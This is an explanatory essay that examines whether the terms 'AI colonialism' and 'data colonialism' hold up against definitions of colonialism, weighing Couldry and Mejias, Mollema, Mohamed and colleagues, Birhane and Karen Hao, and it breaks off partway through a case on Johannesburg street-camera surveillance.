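# AI colonialism and data colonialism: what the terms mean, how they differ and whether the evidence supports them

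## What colonialism, coloniality and dependence mean

"AI colonialism" and "data colonialism" both express the idea that the technology industry relates to much of the world roughly as colonial powers once did. Data colonialism means taking data from people's lives for profit, viewed as a colonial seizure of resources. AI colonialism is broader, covering the labour, minerals, computing power and cultural values that go into building and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both terms come from academic writing, but similar language is now used well outside it. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), the communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who have worked on data colonialism for almost a decade, note that Pope Leo XIV applied the word "colonialism" to the AI industry in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. They also note that several prominent writers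 now call AI companies empires. Whether such language is accurate depends a good deal on what colonialism was, and people who disagree about AI are often using different definitions.

### Colonialism

Historians use "colonialism" mainly for the rule of European states over other parts of the world, which spread from the late fifteenth century and mostly ended in the decades after the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes it as a practice of domination in which one people subjugates another. Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, starts from the same idea and identifies domination, cultural imposition and exploitation as three characteristics that regularly appear in descriptions of colonialism.

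The political philosopher Daniel Butt writes that domination has generally meant that the colonised lost their self-determination and were ruled from a separate political jurisdiction. Cultural imposition is the attempt to impose the coloniser's customs on the colonised. The motive might be a belief in racial superiority, missionary zeal, or a calculation that people who share the coloniser's customs are easier to control. Butt lists the slave trade, the taking of natural resources and cultural property, exploitative terms of trade and the forcible introduction of capitalist production as forms of exploitation.

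Butt does not present these as conditions that every case must meet, because colonies differed too much. British settlers moved to Australia in large numbers, but few moved to British India, and Hong Kong and Malta were maritime enclaves. He worries that a narrow definition would exclude communities that describe the injustice they experienced as colonial, and that a loose one would count almost any unequal relation between countries as colonialism.

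Stricter definitions of colonialism require foreign political rule. The sociologist Julian Go defines it as a foreign state's direct political control of a society, which keeps the population in a legally inferior position. The historian Jürgen Osterhammel describes a minority of foreign invaders who make the fundamental decisions about other people's lives, often to serve interests in a distant capital. British India fits these definitions, but a foreign mining company that buys a concession from an independent government does not, however badly it behaves. "Imperialism" is a broader term, since it can also cover what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls indirect mechanisms of control. Historians, however, often reserve "empire" for a large, expanding state that rules diverse peoples through a hierarchy, as Quinn Slobodian does in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*.

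Whether the term "colonialism" fits AI depends heavily on how one defines "domination". Butt quotes the geographer Ronald Horvath, who defines it as control over the territory "and/or behavior" of others. By that definition, a company that steers what people do might qualify even if it holds none of their land. If domination has to mean rule from a separate jurisdiction, a company would need something close to the powers of a government to qualify.

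### Four components, from one side of the debate

Couldry and Mejias work with a different list. Historic colonialism, according to Couldry and Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection*, their 2019 book, had four components:

1. The colonisers appropriated resources.
2. Unequal social relations secured the appropriation.
3. The economic gains went disproportionately to the colonisers.
4. An ideology justified all of this, for example as the spread of civilisation.

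Couldry and Mejias deliberately leave foreign rule out of their definition of data colonialism. In the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, they explain that they compare the function of colonialism, not its detailed form. They see that function as acquiring resources on a large scale and making the dispossession seem natural. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they also insist that they mean the word "colonialism" literally.

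The list is useful as a yardstick because each component is a factual question that researchers can investigate: who took what, what kept the other party from refusing, who earned how much, and how the takers justified themselves. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, a philosophical paper on AI colonialism, Mollema (2024) treats the four components and Butt's three elements as two ways of analysing the same phenomenon.

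But Couldry and Mejias drew up the list in a book that argues for data colonialism, so it is not surprising that their own case fits. In a lecture reported by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Couldry gave a present-day counterpart for each of the four components. The list also covers cases that few people would call colonial. A landowning class that fences off common land, keeps the villagers too poor to resist, keeps the rents and preaches that God ordained the arrangement would fit all four components, yet landlords and villagers may belong to the same people and live under the same king. The list leaves out the subjugation of one people by another, which is where both Butt and the Stanford entry begin.

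Couldry and Mejias's 2026 essay defines colonialism more loosely still, reducing it to two principles, a drive to seize vast assets globally for the benefit of extractive elites and a mindset that justifies the seizure. Unequal social relations, the second component of the earlier definition, are no longer a separate component. That seems a loss, because those relations distinguish taking from trading.

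A claim about AI can therefore pass the four-component test but fail the stricter one. Passing only the first would establish a pattern of appropriation that resembles colonialism in important respects, but it would not establish colonial rule.

### Neocolonialism and dependence

Most colonies had become independent states by the 1970s, so a charge of colonialism against a present-day company or government usually needs a concept that still applies after independence. Kwame Nkrumah, the president who had led Ghana to independence, gave the best-known one in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965). He argued that a neocolonial state has the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders direct its economy and, through the economy, its policy. He named religious, ideological and cultural methods of control as well as economic and political ones. One of his economic examples, summarised in SuperSummary's study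 guide to the book, is a state that must take the dominant power's manufactured goods.

Dependency theory explains the poverty of some countries by their place in the world economy. Two of its terms also appear in writing on AI. The metropole is the centre of power, and the periphery is the less powerful territory subordinate to it. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) summarises the theory as linking present underdevelopment, and the economic imbalance between countries, to colonial history. Typically, the periphery exports raw materials and buys back finished goods. Colonial governments had often built such economies deliberately. Open Oregon's university textbook *Foundations of Global Inequality* describes how they replaced varied local farming with a single crop for export.

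Suppose a country grows 1,000 tonnes of cotton and sells it abroad at $1,500 a tonne, earning $1.5 million. Foreign mills turn each tonne into cloth worth $6,000, so the country's earnings can buy back the cloth from only 250 tonnes. The other three quarters of the cloth's value covers machines, wages, taxes and profits abroad, where the skills of the trade also stay. Nobody in the country has a say in the price of either cotton or cloth. If raw cotton falls to $1,000 a tonne while cloth stays at the same price, the same harvest buys back the cloth from only about 167 tonnes.

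Dependence is a country's reliance on foreign suppliers that it cannot easily replace and whose terms it does not set. The numbers alone do not establish it. If the cotton growers could switch to other mills next year, or build their own, they would have a bad deal but would not be dependent. Dependence amounts to neocolonialism only if someone outside the country can use it to direct what the country does.

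The cotton example does not support Open Oregon's strong claim that the wealth of the rich and the poverty of the poor are two sides of one relation of extraction, because the cotton country ends up with cloth it would otherwise lack. Butt, discussing historical colonialism, suggests that whether a country was harmed depends on the comparison. Most people compare what happened with a world in which the two peoples never met. He thinks it may be better to compare it with a world in which they dealt with each other extensively, by consent and without domination or exploitation. The cotton country has gained compared with no trade, but it may have lost a great deal compared with fair trade. The same choice of comparison comes up whenever somebody defends a low-paid job or a free online service by saying that people are better off with it than without it.

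"Neocolonial" is also easy to overuse. Couldry and Mejias (2021) report in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, warned against assuming that every international power relation is neocolonial. He also objected that crude versions of the charge treat formerly colonised countries as mere victims, incapable of change or of acting for themselves. His warning is harder to dismiss because he did not reject the whole approach and proposed a decolonial perspective of his own.

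### Coloniality and the Global South

Coloniality is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's name for the hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that outlasted formal colonial rule. These are less visible than foreign control of an economy. His essay *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, which appeared in English in 2007, begins with the conquest of Latin America. In his account, the conquest started a violent concentration of the world's resources in the hands of a small European minority and produced a ranking of peoples and their knowledge.

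His fuller phrase, the "coloniality of power", has four dimensions, which Mohamed and colleagues list as authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity (how people understand the world and themselves). Mollema links each to an institution or outlook: authority to the nation-state, labour to capitalism, sex to the bourgeois family, and the way people understand one another to Eurocentrism. The language of teaching is one example of coloniality. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o objected to the unquestioned use of English, which a school in an independent country can continue for generations without any foreign official requiring it.

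To establish neocolonialism, a person therefore has to show that an outsider directs things, whereas coloniality requires only that a ranking with colonial origins still shapes who gets what or whose knowledge counts. The people who reproduce that ranking may not intend to. This makes the concept well suited to software, whose designers can build in assumptions they never noticed. It also makes the concept hard to test, because almost any present inequality between a rich country and a former colony has some colonial history behind it, and a test would have to show how much of the inequality that history explains.

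The countries disadvantaged by these hierarchies are usually called the Global South, meaning the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries. Some authors use the term more broadly. Mollema includes oppressed and marginalised groups within rich countries, and counts China, Russia and the oppressive elites of poor countries as part of the North. This wider sense reflects differences in power within countries, but it is hard to apply to statistics on trade, wages or data centres, which are nearly always reported by country. Mohamed and colleagues, who favour the decolonial approach, caution that pairs such as North and South or metropole and periphery can reduce people's actual experience to a binary.

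### How an AI system is made, and where the charge arises

A developer first collects data, which for a language model means an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other sources. Chips in data centres then train the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output fits the data. These chips and data centres, known as "compute", require mined minerals to build and a great deal of electricity to run. Developers train the model further using the results of data work, which is paid labour that labels, writes, rates or filters material. Deployment means putting the finished model into use. Usually the developer runs it in data centres and sells access, but anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. What users type may become data for the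 next model.

Critics have alleged a colonial relation at nearly all of these steps. At the data step, Couldry and Mejias object that developers treat almost everything artists, writers and musicians create as material they may use for training. According to SMA's *“Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age*, the Pope's encyclical objects to the extraction of health data from whole regions that are structurally fragile and have little geopolitical influence.

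The allegation about data work rests partly on interviews. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that the industry relies on existing social inequalities and unequal power between countries. According to a summary by Commbox, the encyclical expresses concern for the injured and worn-down bodies of the people who extract rare earth elements. Couldry and Mejias also include the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes.

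For compute and training, critics focus on ownership rather than extraction. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026), warns that countries will become "permanent digital tenants" if foreigners own the servers, algorithms and patents behind their banks, courts, hospitals and farms. This prediction is close to Nkrumah's picture of a state that is independent only formally. For deployment, Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic coloniality" to describe how algorithms can reproduce colonial power relations when they allocate resources or influence behaviour. Mollema makes the related charge that AI systems impose Western values on the Global South.

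## Data colonialism: the appropriation of daily life as data

Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016) introduced the term "data colonialism" in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*. They used it as a metaphor to explain how companies come to own, and profit from, the data that people generate in daily life. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, credits digital rights activists in the Global South with developing and popularising related ideas at around the same time.

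The theory behind the metaphor came from the geographer David Harvey, who had reworked Karl Marx's idea of "primitive accumulation". Marx used the term for the seizures that started capitalism by putting land and other means of production in the hands of a few and leaving everyone else to sell their labour. He treated this stage as finished. Harvey argued that it never stopped, and renamed it "accumulation by dispossession". In his account, investors with idle money look for assets they can get for little or nothing and put to profitable use. One of his modern examples is intellectual property rights over a population's genetic material.

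Thatcher and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to personal data. Suppose somebody posts a photo of her lunch on Instagram. The post is worth almost nothing until a company links it to her earlier posts, her friends and her movements, and to the same information about millions of other people. The company can then predict what people like her will buy. She cannot link the data herself, but the licence agreement she accepted when she installed the app gives the company the right to do so. Thatcher and colleagues cite a 2012 figure that firms were linking and selling more than 1,500 data points per person.

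Thatcher and colleagues also used the metaphor to criticise early enthusiasts' description of the internet as a frontier open to pioneers. One of those enthusiasts, Howard Rheingold, wrote cheerfully in 1993 that virtual communities had "colonized" his life. Thatcher and colleagues instead cast companies as the settlers and everyday life as the territory. They acknowledged that they wrote from a Western perspective, about Silicon Valley and its imitators. The "colony" in this first version of the idea is a part of anybody's life, and it need not involve a formerly colonised country.

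### From a metaphor to a literal claim

Couldry and Mejias turned the metaphor into a literal claim in *Data colonialism* (2018) and then in *The Costs of Connection*. In LSE's *Are we giving away too much online?* (2024), Couldry says that they did not coin the term but were the first to see data colonialism as "a new stage in the evolution of colonialism".

The disagreement is over which history explains the data industry. On Harvey's account, capitalism explains it and colonialism is a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias think this gets the past wrong, because industrial capitalism grew out of the resources that European powers had gathered from their colonies. They cite the historian Sven Beckert, who places slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history. Cotton planters in the American South achieved all-encompassing control of workers before most factory owners did. If a new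 kind of economy grew out of a vast seizure of resources then, the same might be happening again with data.

Couldry and Mejias deny outright that data extraction is a new slavery, since nothing compares with the violence of that institution. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, points out that in their 2024 book, *Data Grab*, they also disclaim a "literal comparison" with historic colonialism and speak of a "new colonialism". They can reject that comparison and still call data extraction colonialism in a literal sense, just as someone can literally mean that a cyberattack is an act of war without claiming that anyone fired a shot. Whether the word applies depends on what defines colonialism. For Mejias, in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, it is the function of dispossession, so a reader who holds to one of the stricter definitions can accept all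 his facts and still reject the word.

### How daily life becomes a resource

Couldry and Mejias begin their argument for data colonialism by rejecting the business cliché that data is the new oil. They say that data exists only once somebody has set up a way to record things, whereas oil was underground before anybody drilled for it. In *Datafication*, Mejias and Couldry (2019) adopt a definition of data as material that people produce by abstracting the world into categories and measures.

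A shopping list on a scrap of paper is not data in Couldry and Mejias's sense. The same list in Google's note-taking app is data, and what Google's algorithms can gather from everybody's lists is even more clearly data. Companies therefore have to arrange life so that it yields data. Couldry and Mejias give the example of the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who kept fainting because she forgot to drink water. An app called WaterMinder reminds its users to drink, sets them quotas, tracks their progress and lets them share their achievements. Rooney wrote that she had "contracted out one of the essential functions of my body". Before such apps, thirst left no record that anyone could profit from.

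Couldry and Mejias explain why people put up with this using the concept of data relations, meaning the relations between people and institutions that make data available for extraction. They model the concept on labour relations. Most people find it normal to sell forty hours a week to an employer, but it took a great deal of law, habit and economic pressure to make it feel that way. They think data relations are becoming just as normal. The two can coincide, as when an Amazon warehouse worker sells her labour while the company tracks her movements.

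Several things hold data relations in place:

- **Convenience.** The service is useful, and accepting the terms takes one click.
- **Other users.** Each person who joins a platform makes it costlier for the rest to leave. In China, as LSE describes, people use WeChat to chat, shop, get credit and submit tax returns.
- **Law.** Couldry and Mejias borrow from the legal scholar Julie Cohen a comparison with *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that land belonged to no one. Companies and governments treat data as similarly "just there".

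Social media is only a small part of data colonialism. In *Colonized by Data*, a talk at Harvard, Couldry and Mejias (2019) also cite workplace surveillance, delivery tracking, smart fridges and an estimate from an IBM annual report that 80 per cent of important data is held inside companies. Because data is collected in so many places, they expect little from one person's decision to delete an app.

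From this, Couldry and Mejias conclude that companies are seizing resources in a way comparable to the taking of land. But land, once taken, is gone, while a person whose run or meal has become data has still had the run or the meal. Couldry and Mejias's best answer to this objection concerns freedom. Drawing on Hegel and on the Argentinean-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel, they argue that a person needs some space in which no outside system comes between her and her thoughts about her own life. Continuous tracking erodes that space. So users do lose something, though not the data. However, a police state can inflict the same loss without making money from it, which suggests that the harm comes from surveillance in general.

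It is harder to say whether the seizure is comparable in scale. Thatcher and colleagues cite a 2011 consultancy estimate that personal location data might yield up to $600 billion a year. That was under one per cent of world output at the time, but the estimate covered only one kind of data, so it is weak evidence either way. Couldry and Mejias rely more on consequences. They say capitalism took two centuries to emerge from colonialism, so nobody should expect to know yet where data extraction will lead. That is reasonable, but the boldest part of the thesis is therefore still a forecast.

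Arun, who largely admires Couldry and Mejias's work, worries that the comparison with land can mislead because it suggests that data has a raw form. She thinks the violence of recording people as data is less like stealing a community's land than like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. On this view, the harm comes from the categories used to sort people. An algorithm trained on other people's records may refuse someone a visa or a job because of how it classifies them, which leaves them worse off even if no company took anything from them. Couldry and Mejias also recognise this harm, but the term "data grab" describes it poorly.

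### A surviving legacy and a new stage

Couldry and Mejias make the literal claim in two ways. The first is that a neocolonial legacy still shapes how capitalism develops. Their example is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in Africa and elsewhere free access to a limited set of online services. Old inequalities in wealth and infrastructure made the offer attractive, and a company in California decided which services it included. The second, more ambitious version is that extracting value through data is itself a new stage of colonialism, on a par with the original seizure of land, resources and labour.

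The legacy claim and the new-stage claim need different evidence. The legacy claim requires evidence that formerly colonised countries do worse out of the data economy and that their colonial history helps explain why. The new-stage claim requires a seizure of historic size, but it could be true even if companies extracted data from every country equally. Free Basics is decent evidence of a legacy but almost no evidence of a new stage. Evidence that a phone company tracks teenagers in Ohio would have no bearing on whether Africa's colonial past still matters.

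In Couldry and Mejias's 2024 summary of *Data Grab*, the two claims run together. Inequalities from five hundred years of colonialism live on, they write, and now converge with those of a data grab whose technical means are only three or four decades old. Arun would go a little further and say that the new colonialism builds on the old one. Both may well be right, but readers should notice which claim a given example supports, because the legacy claim has the more familiar evidence and the new-stage claim is the distinctive one. (Michael Kwet's theory of "digital colonialism" is closer to the legacy claim.)

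### The Requerimiento and the terms of service

Both of Couldry and Mejias's books draw a historical comparison with the Requerimiento, or "requirement", a Spanish text of 1513. Conquistadors would arrive outside a village in the Americas in the middle of the night and read it aloud in Spanish, which the villagers did not know. If the villagers did not submit to the Church and the Spanish Crown, the conquistadors threatened to make war on them, enslave them along with their wives and children, and take their goods.

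In their Harvard talk, Couldry and Mejias compared this with the terms of service for Google's Chrome browser. Anyone who clicked "accept" gave Google a perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to reproduce, adapt, publish and distribute whatever they submitted or posted through the service. Couldry and Mejias were using an old version of the terms, and told the audience that Google had since revised it.

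The comparison is partly apt, because in both cases the stronger party writes a text that the weaker party cannot follow, goes through a formality, and then treats the matter as agreed. Thatcher and colleagues cite research that found people rarely read licence agreements. They also quote the technologist Jaron Lanier, who thinks people click "yes" because the only other option is to boycott the company, which is getting harder.

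The comparison works much less well for refusal, because villagers who refused faced war, while people who refused Google's terms had to use another browser. What was taken also differs. Google's licence was non-exclusive, so users kept their rights in what they had posted. The licence covered material that people chose to post, whereas the thesis is mostly about behavioural records that companies gather in the background, so a privacy policy would have been a closer parallel.

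Couldry and Mejias attribute the lack of violence in data colonialism to the social relations that companies can already draw on. The Spanish had no existing relations with the people whose gold they wanted, so they could get it only by force or deception. Companies today can rely on two centuries of contracts, wages and consumer habits, which need only a little adjustment, so Couldry and Mejias see "no violence necessary yet". This plausibly explains why the methods differ, but the Requerimiento horrifies modern readers mainly because of its threats, and the terms of service contain no such threats.

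### Users in rich countries, companies in China

Spain could mine silver only where there was silver, but Couldry and Mejias argue that companies can extract data wherever people live, because the resource is human life. In their view, somebody in New York can be a subject of data colonialism as much as somebody in Nairobi, though they expect the consequences to be worst where extraction overlaps with the legacy of historic colonialism. Their Harvard talk distinguishes an external colonialism, between countries that supply data and countries that extract it, from an internal one, in which companies extract data from people in the extracting countries themselves. *Data colonialism comes home to the US*, a post by Couldry and Mejias (2025), applies the idea to developments in the American government.

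Couldry and Mejias criticise a related theory on the same ground. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" concerns humanitarian agencies' use of data about refugees, mostly in the Global South, and they ask whether similar extraction from poor people in rich countries would count. Excluding it seems to leave out people in much the same position, but including it weakens the theory's special tie to the Global South.

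The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies. Couldry and Mejias call the companies that build the means of extraction the "social quantification sector", and list Alibaba, Baidu and WeChat alongside Facebook and Google. According to Mavrlja's *Review of Mejias and Couldry’s Data Grab*, the book describes two data empires: an American one of five companies, and a Chinese one made up of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. On this view, a company counts as a coloniser because of what it does, so Chinese companies can qualify even though foreign empires once forced concessions from China. Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects to this treatment of China as part of a wider complaint that the theory is essentialist.

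Applying one standard to every company is a strength of the theory. A critic who condemned Google for tracking people but excused Tencent would be hard to take seriously. But this breadth also makes the comparison with colonialism harder to apply. *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023) identifies today's colonisers as the corporations that provide what seem like basic services for living. When Tencent collects data from people in Shenzhen, where it has its headquarters, the company and its users belong to the same country and largely to the same people. That might be exploitative or dangerous, but it is difficult to say that one people has colonised another.

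### A fitness app in London

Couldry and Mejias's summary of *Data Grab* includes the case of a woman who discovers that her fitness app is selling everything she records to third parties, with unknown effects on her health insurance premiums. Suppose that she lives in London and that her app, a free one for runners made by an American company, records her routes, heart rate, weight and sleep. Her case can be compared with the four components of historic colonialism that Couldry and Mejias say persist in data colonialism.

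The company certainly appropriates something when it copies an intimate record of her body and sells it to buyers she has never heard of. Her click on "accept" is hardly informed agreement. But she keeps her own copy, and the record would not exist without the company's software. Couldry and Mejias could reply that the company designed the software to turn her running into something it could sell, and that she had no part in that decision.

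Her relation to the company is also unequal, because it writes the terms and knows who the buyers are. If her running club organises its races through the app, she would lose more than a training log by leaving. But she can still delete the app, and she has legal rights that the people who heard the Requerimiento did not. Britain's data protection law follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and entitles people to know that a company is processing their data and why. Couldry and Mejias welcome the GDPR as a challenge to the industry's assumptions, but they doubt that consent can protect people as the law intends. An insurer might combine her sleep records, postcode and supermarket purchases, each from a different seller, and conclude that she is a bad risk. Even if she had agreed to each sale, she would not have agreed to that inference.

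Suppose the app has ten million users and the company earns £3 a year from each one's data, or £30 million in total. She could not sell her own records for even £3, because buyers want the whole set. In return for her data, she receives a training log for which she might have paid £20. The company gets all the cash, but she is still better off than she would be with no app. She may be much worse off than she would be with an app that kept her records private, and a £100 rise in her insurance premium would wipe out any benefit in either comparison. She would probably never learn why it had gone up. Her pension fund may also own shares in the company, a complication that The Ideas Letter raises about users in rich countries generally.

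The app also has a justifying ideology, since its makers promise health, convenience and a community of runners. In LSE's account, Couldry and Mejias call this sort of promise a "civilising narrative", which serves the purpose that progress and Christian salvation once served for colonial powers. The promise does make the taking look like a favour. But colonial ideologies also ranked peoples and held that the colonised were inferior and needed their colonisers to improve them, which nobody at the app company thinks about Londoners.

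The fit is therefore good on appropriation and fairly good on the division of gains, but weaker on unequal relations and ideology. It would improve if the same woman lived in a former colony whose regulator could not afford to pursue an American company, and where no local firm or pension fund shared in the profits. The app would collect the same heart rate and routes, but her country would have less power over the company.

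## AI colonialism: domination in the making and use of AI systems

Whether the runner lives in London or in a former colony makes only a modest difference in Couldry and Mejias's theory. It matters much more to most people who write about AI colonialism, because they are concerned mainly with formerly colonized peoples and see the taking of data as only one of the harms.

### Mollema's definition

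Mollema uses "AI colonialism" to describe how developing and deploying AI systems perpetuates, amplifies and creates injustices characteristic of colonialism. He follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young in dividing these injustices into domination, which obstructs a group's self-determination, and oppression, which limits what its members can do and express.

Suppose a government builds a system to score welfare applicants and trains it on files from officials who treated one ethnic group harshly. The system perpetuates an injustice, and also amplifies it if the officials saw a few thousand people a year and the system scores millions. "Instigate" covers more cases, because an AI system could start an injustice among people with no colonial past. The phrase "characteristic of colonialism" then has to distinguish AI colonialism from AI injustice in general. Mollema offers no test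 for this beyond the lists of features he takes from Butt and from Couldry and Mejias.

His definition is more careful than most, but the field has not adopted it as a standard, and many authors use the term without defining it. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, which opened a 2022 series called "AI Colonialism", explains the idea through parallels with the Spanish empire. In The Jakarta Post's *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia’s female gig workers* (2026), a researcher still presents the term as their own, writing of "what I call AI colonialism", and uses it to describe how powerful actors, often in the Global North, use AI to exploit workers in the Global South.

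### Political, ecological and epistemic reasons

Mollema gives three reasons why AI needs decolonising. The political one starts from the premise that digital capitalism, the part of the economy that runs on data, continues the colonial seizure of resources. AI speeds this up, he argues, because companies can make money from anything they can turn into data. He concludes that AI extends the colonial project.

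The premise about continuity most needs evidence, because a company can exploit people without continuing anything that Spain or Britain began. Mollema uses the Netherlands as one example, blaming a system called SyRI for unfair debts and the separation of children from minority families. He seems to have merged two affairs. SyRI was a welfare-fraud system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, whereas the debts and separations came from a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority used a different risk model. In both affairs a government mistreated its own residents, which counts as colonial only if "Global South" is used in the wide sense that includes marginalised groups in rich countries.

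Mollema's ecological reason is that AI needs minerals and electricity, and that Southern countries suffer the damage while Northern ones enjoy the benefits. He adds that talk of AI as a solution to climate change makes people less willing to confront the damage. The argument needs figures for AI's own share of the mining, because the same cobalt and lithium go into phones and electric cars. It also needs evidence of where the damage occurs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) mentions lakes of toxic waste from rare-earth mining at Bayan Obo, but that is in China, which Mollema counts as part of the North.

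The epistemic reason, which concerns knowledge, is that AI systems learn from records full of old prejudices and present the results as neutral fact. Muldoon and Wu give the example of ImageNet, a collection of pictures widely used to train image-recognition systems. About 45 per cent of its images came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. A system trained on it might learn that brides wear white and fail to recognise an Indian bride in red.

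Mollema concludes from such cases that AI "cannot but reproduce" racist and sexist content, and he dismisses correcting bias as a distraction. This is too strong, because developers can change what a model produces by training it further. The important question is how far the correction works and for whom. He also warns of "epistemicide", the killing of a people's knowledge. Proving that would require finding a community that lost knowledge because of AI, which is much harder than finding a skewed dataset.

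The three reasons are independent. A model that ran entirely on clean power could still treat Western habits as universal, and a reader might accept the ecological reason but reject the other two.

### Algorithmic coloniality and its five sites

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, make a more cautious claim. Under their definition, "algorithmic coloniality" exists wherever algorithms carry forward inequalities with a colonial history, even if nobody is a coloniser today. They look for it at five "sites of coloniality".

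**Decision systems.** Police forces, welfare offices and hospitals use predictions to decide whom to watch or help. Mohamed and colleagues describe an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but last year's treatment cost $10,000 for a white patient and $6,000 for a Black patient who found it harder to get care. The algorithm ranks the white patient as needier. This can happen without anyone intending it, so it is a good example of coloniality if colonial history explains why the spending differed. The link is fairly direct for Black Americans, because their ancestors' enslavement was part of European colonisation.

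**Hidden labour.** People label data for low pay, often in former colonies and with few legal protections. The best-known cases are in Kenya and Venezuela. Mohamed and colleagues call the situation complicated because the work also brings income and flexible hours.

**Testing on weakly protected populations.** Companies test systems in places where the law allows what their home countries would forbid, a practice known as ethics dumping. Mohamed and colleagues report that the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in Britain and America. This order is only partly right, because the company worked on the 2016 American election before the Kenyan one. Still, weak data protection was part of what attracted the company to both countries.

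**Governance.** Rich countries write most of the ethical guidelines and international rules. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 summit declaration on data flows, because they felt it ignored their priorities. Their objection supports the complaint that rich countries write the rules, but their refusal also suggests that large developing countries can reject such agreements, which colonies could not do.

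In development projects, donors and companies offer AI as a remedy for poverty without giving the recipients much say. Mohamed and colleagues attribute many failures in this field to paternalism and recommend that communities help design the systems meant for them.

A case qualifies as a site if it shows structural inequality that someone can place in a colonial history, which is an easy condition to meet. The testing site is the most convincing of the five because researchers can check whether a company compared legal protections and went where they were weakest. The development site has the least support, since donors can be just as paternalistic towards the poor of their own country.

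### Corporate power, supply chains and unequal countries

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that governments drove traditional colonialism by force, while corporations now drive algorithmic colonialism by selling AI as the answer to social problems. She thinks Western systems suit African problems badly and crowd out local developers, which leaves African countries dependent on foreign software. Muldoon and Wu report her figure that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. Most small economies import most of their software, so this figure shows reliance rather than domination.

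Muldoon and Wu start from Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", a system of control that he divided into four domains. They concentrate on two of these, the economy and knowledge, and use the matrix to describe a "colonial supply chain of AI". People mine minerals in Africa, China and Latin America, often in dangerous conditions. Factories in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea refine the materials and assemble components. Workers in poorer countries label data, and well-paid engineers in Western technology hubs build the models. Quijano had argued that colonial economies assigned work by race, reserving wages for white people and imposing slavery or serfdom on others. Muldoon and Wu see the AI industry's distribution of good and bad jobs as a descendant of this arrangement.

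The resemblance to colonialism is real at both ends of the supply chain, but the middle is harder for the theory to explain, because Taiwan and South Korea were Japanese colonies until 1945 and now hold some of the most profitable positions in the industry. A colonial past evidently does not fix a country's place permanently. Muldoon and Wu acknowledge a similar difficulty with China, which European powers once exploited and which now pursues its own expansion in Africa. They also note that Mexico has barred private companies from mining its lithium, which a colony could not have done.

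In *The New Empire of AI*, Rachel Adams, a South African scholar of AI governance, argues that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and that the gap has colonial roots. She also draws attention to exclusion. Even if no company takes its data or underpays its workers, a country can lose out because it lacks the electricity, skills and capital to use AI while its competitors move ahead. Exclusion may prove to be the largest harm, but it is also the least like colonialism, since colonial powers did not ignore their colonies.

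### Karen Hao's series and book

The journalist Karen Hao brought these arguments to a wider public in the MIT Technology Review series. In her introduction, she compares AI companies' pursuit of users with the colonial pursuit of land, since every new user gives a company another subject for its algorithms and another source of data. She also compares the industry's cheap and insecure labour with colonial labour. In her view, an unspoken belief that people in the Global South need or deserve less helps keep their pay low. Low pay alone does not show this, because a company without this belief would also pay the local going rate if it could.

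Hao argues that the AI industry enriches the powerful at the expense of the poor by subtler means than colonial violence, and that the people who lose out are often in communities that empires had already impoverished. She writes that saying AI companies repeat colonial violence would "diminish the depth of past traumas".

Her book *Empire of AI* (2025), largely a history of OpenAI, develops the comparison. She argues that AI companies, like empires, claim resources that belong to others, such as artists' work and personal data, and exploit labour around the world. She adds that they employ or fund so many AI researchers that they shape what the public knows about the technology, and that they justify their expansion as a mission for humanity, which they must complete before a worse rival does. The point about research is the most original. Colonial governments also controlled much of what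 outsiders learned about their colonies, and a company that pays its own experts has a comparable advantage over its critics. One of the book's figures, for a data centre's water use, was far too high.

Two cases from the 2022 series concern AI in use, so they allow a test of the argument away from mines and labelling offices.

### Cameras in Johannesburg

In April 2022 the South African company Vumacam had more than 6,600 street cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. Pulitzer Center's *South Africa’s Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) reports that private security companies rent the camera feeds, for which Vumacam charged 730 rand (about $50) per camera a month in 2019. Software learns what is normal in front of each camera from 100 hours of footage, then flags anything unusual. A worker dismisses the alert or passes it to a dispatcher, who may send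 a guard or call the police. In one control room, the worker dismissed alerts about a man running, a woman texting in a hall and another woman walking too close to a car.

Other software reads number plates and looks for wanted cars. Security companies can add plates to a shared list, which drops any plate that still has no police case number after 48 hours. They can also keep private lists and add any plate they like to them.

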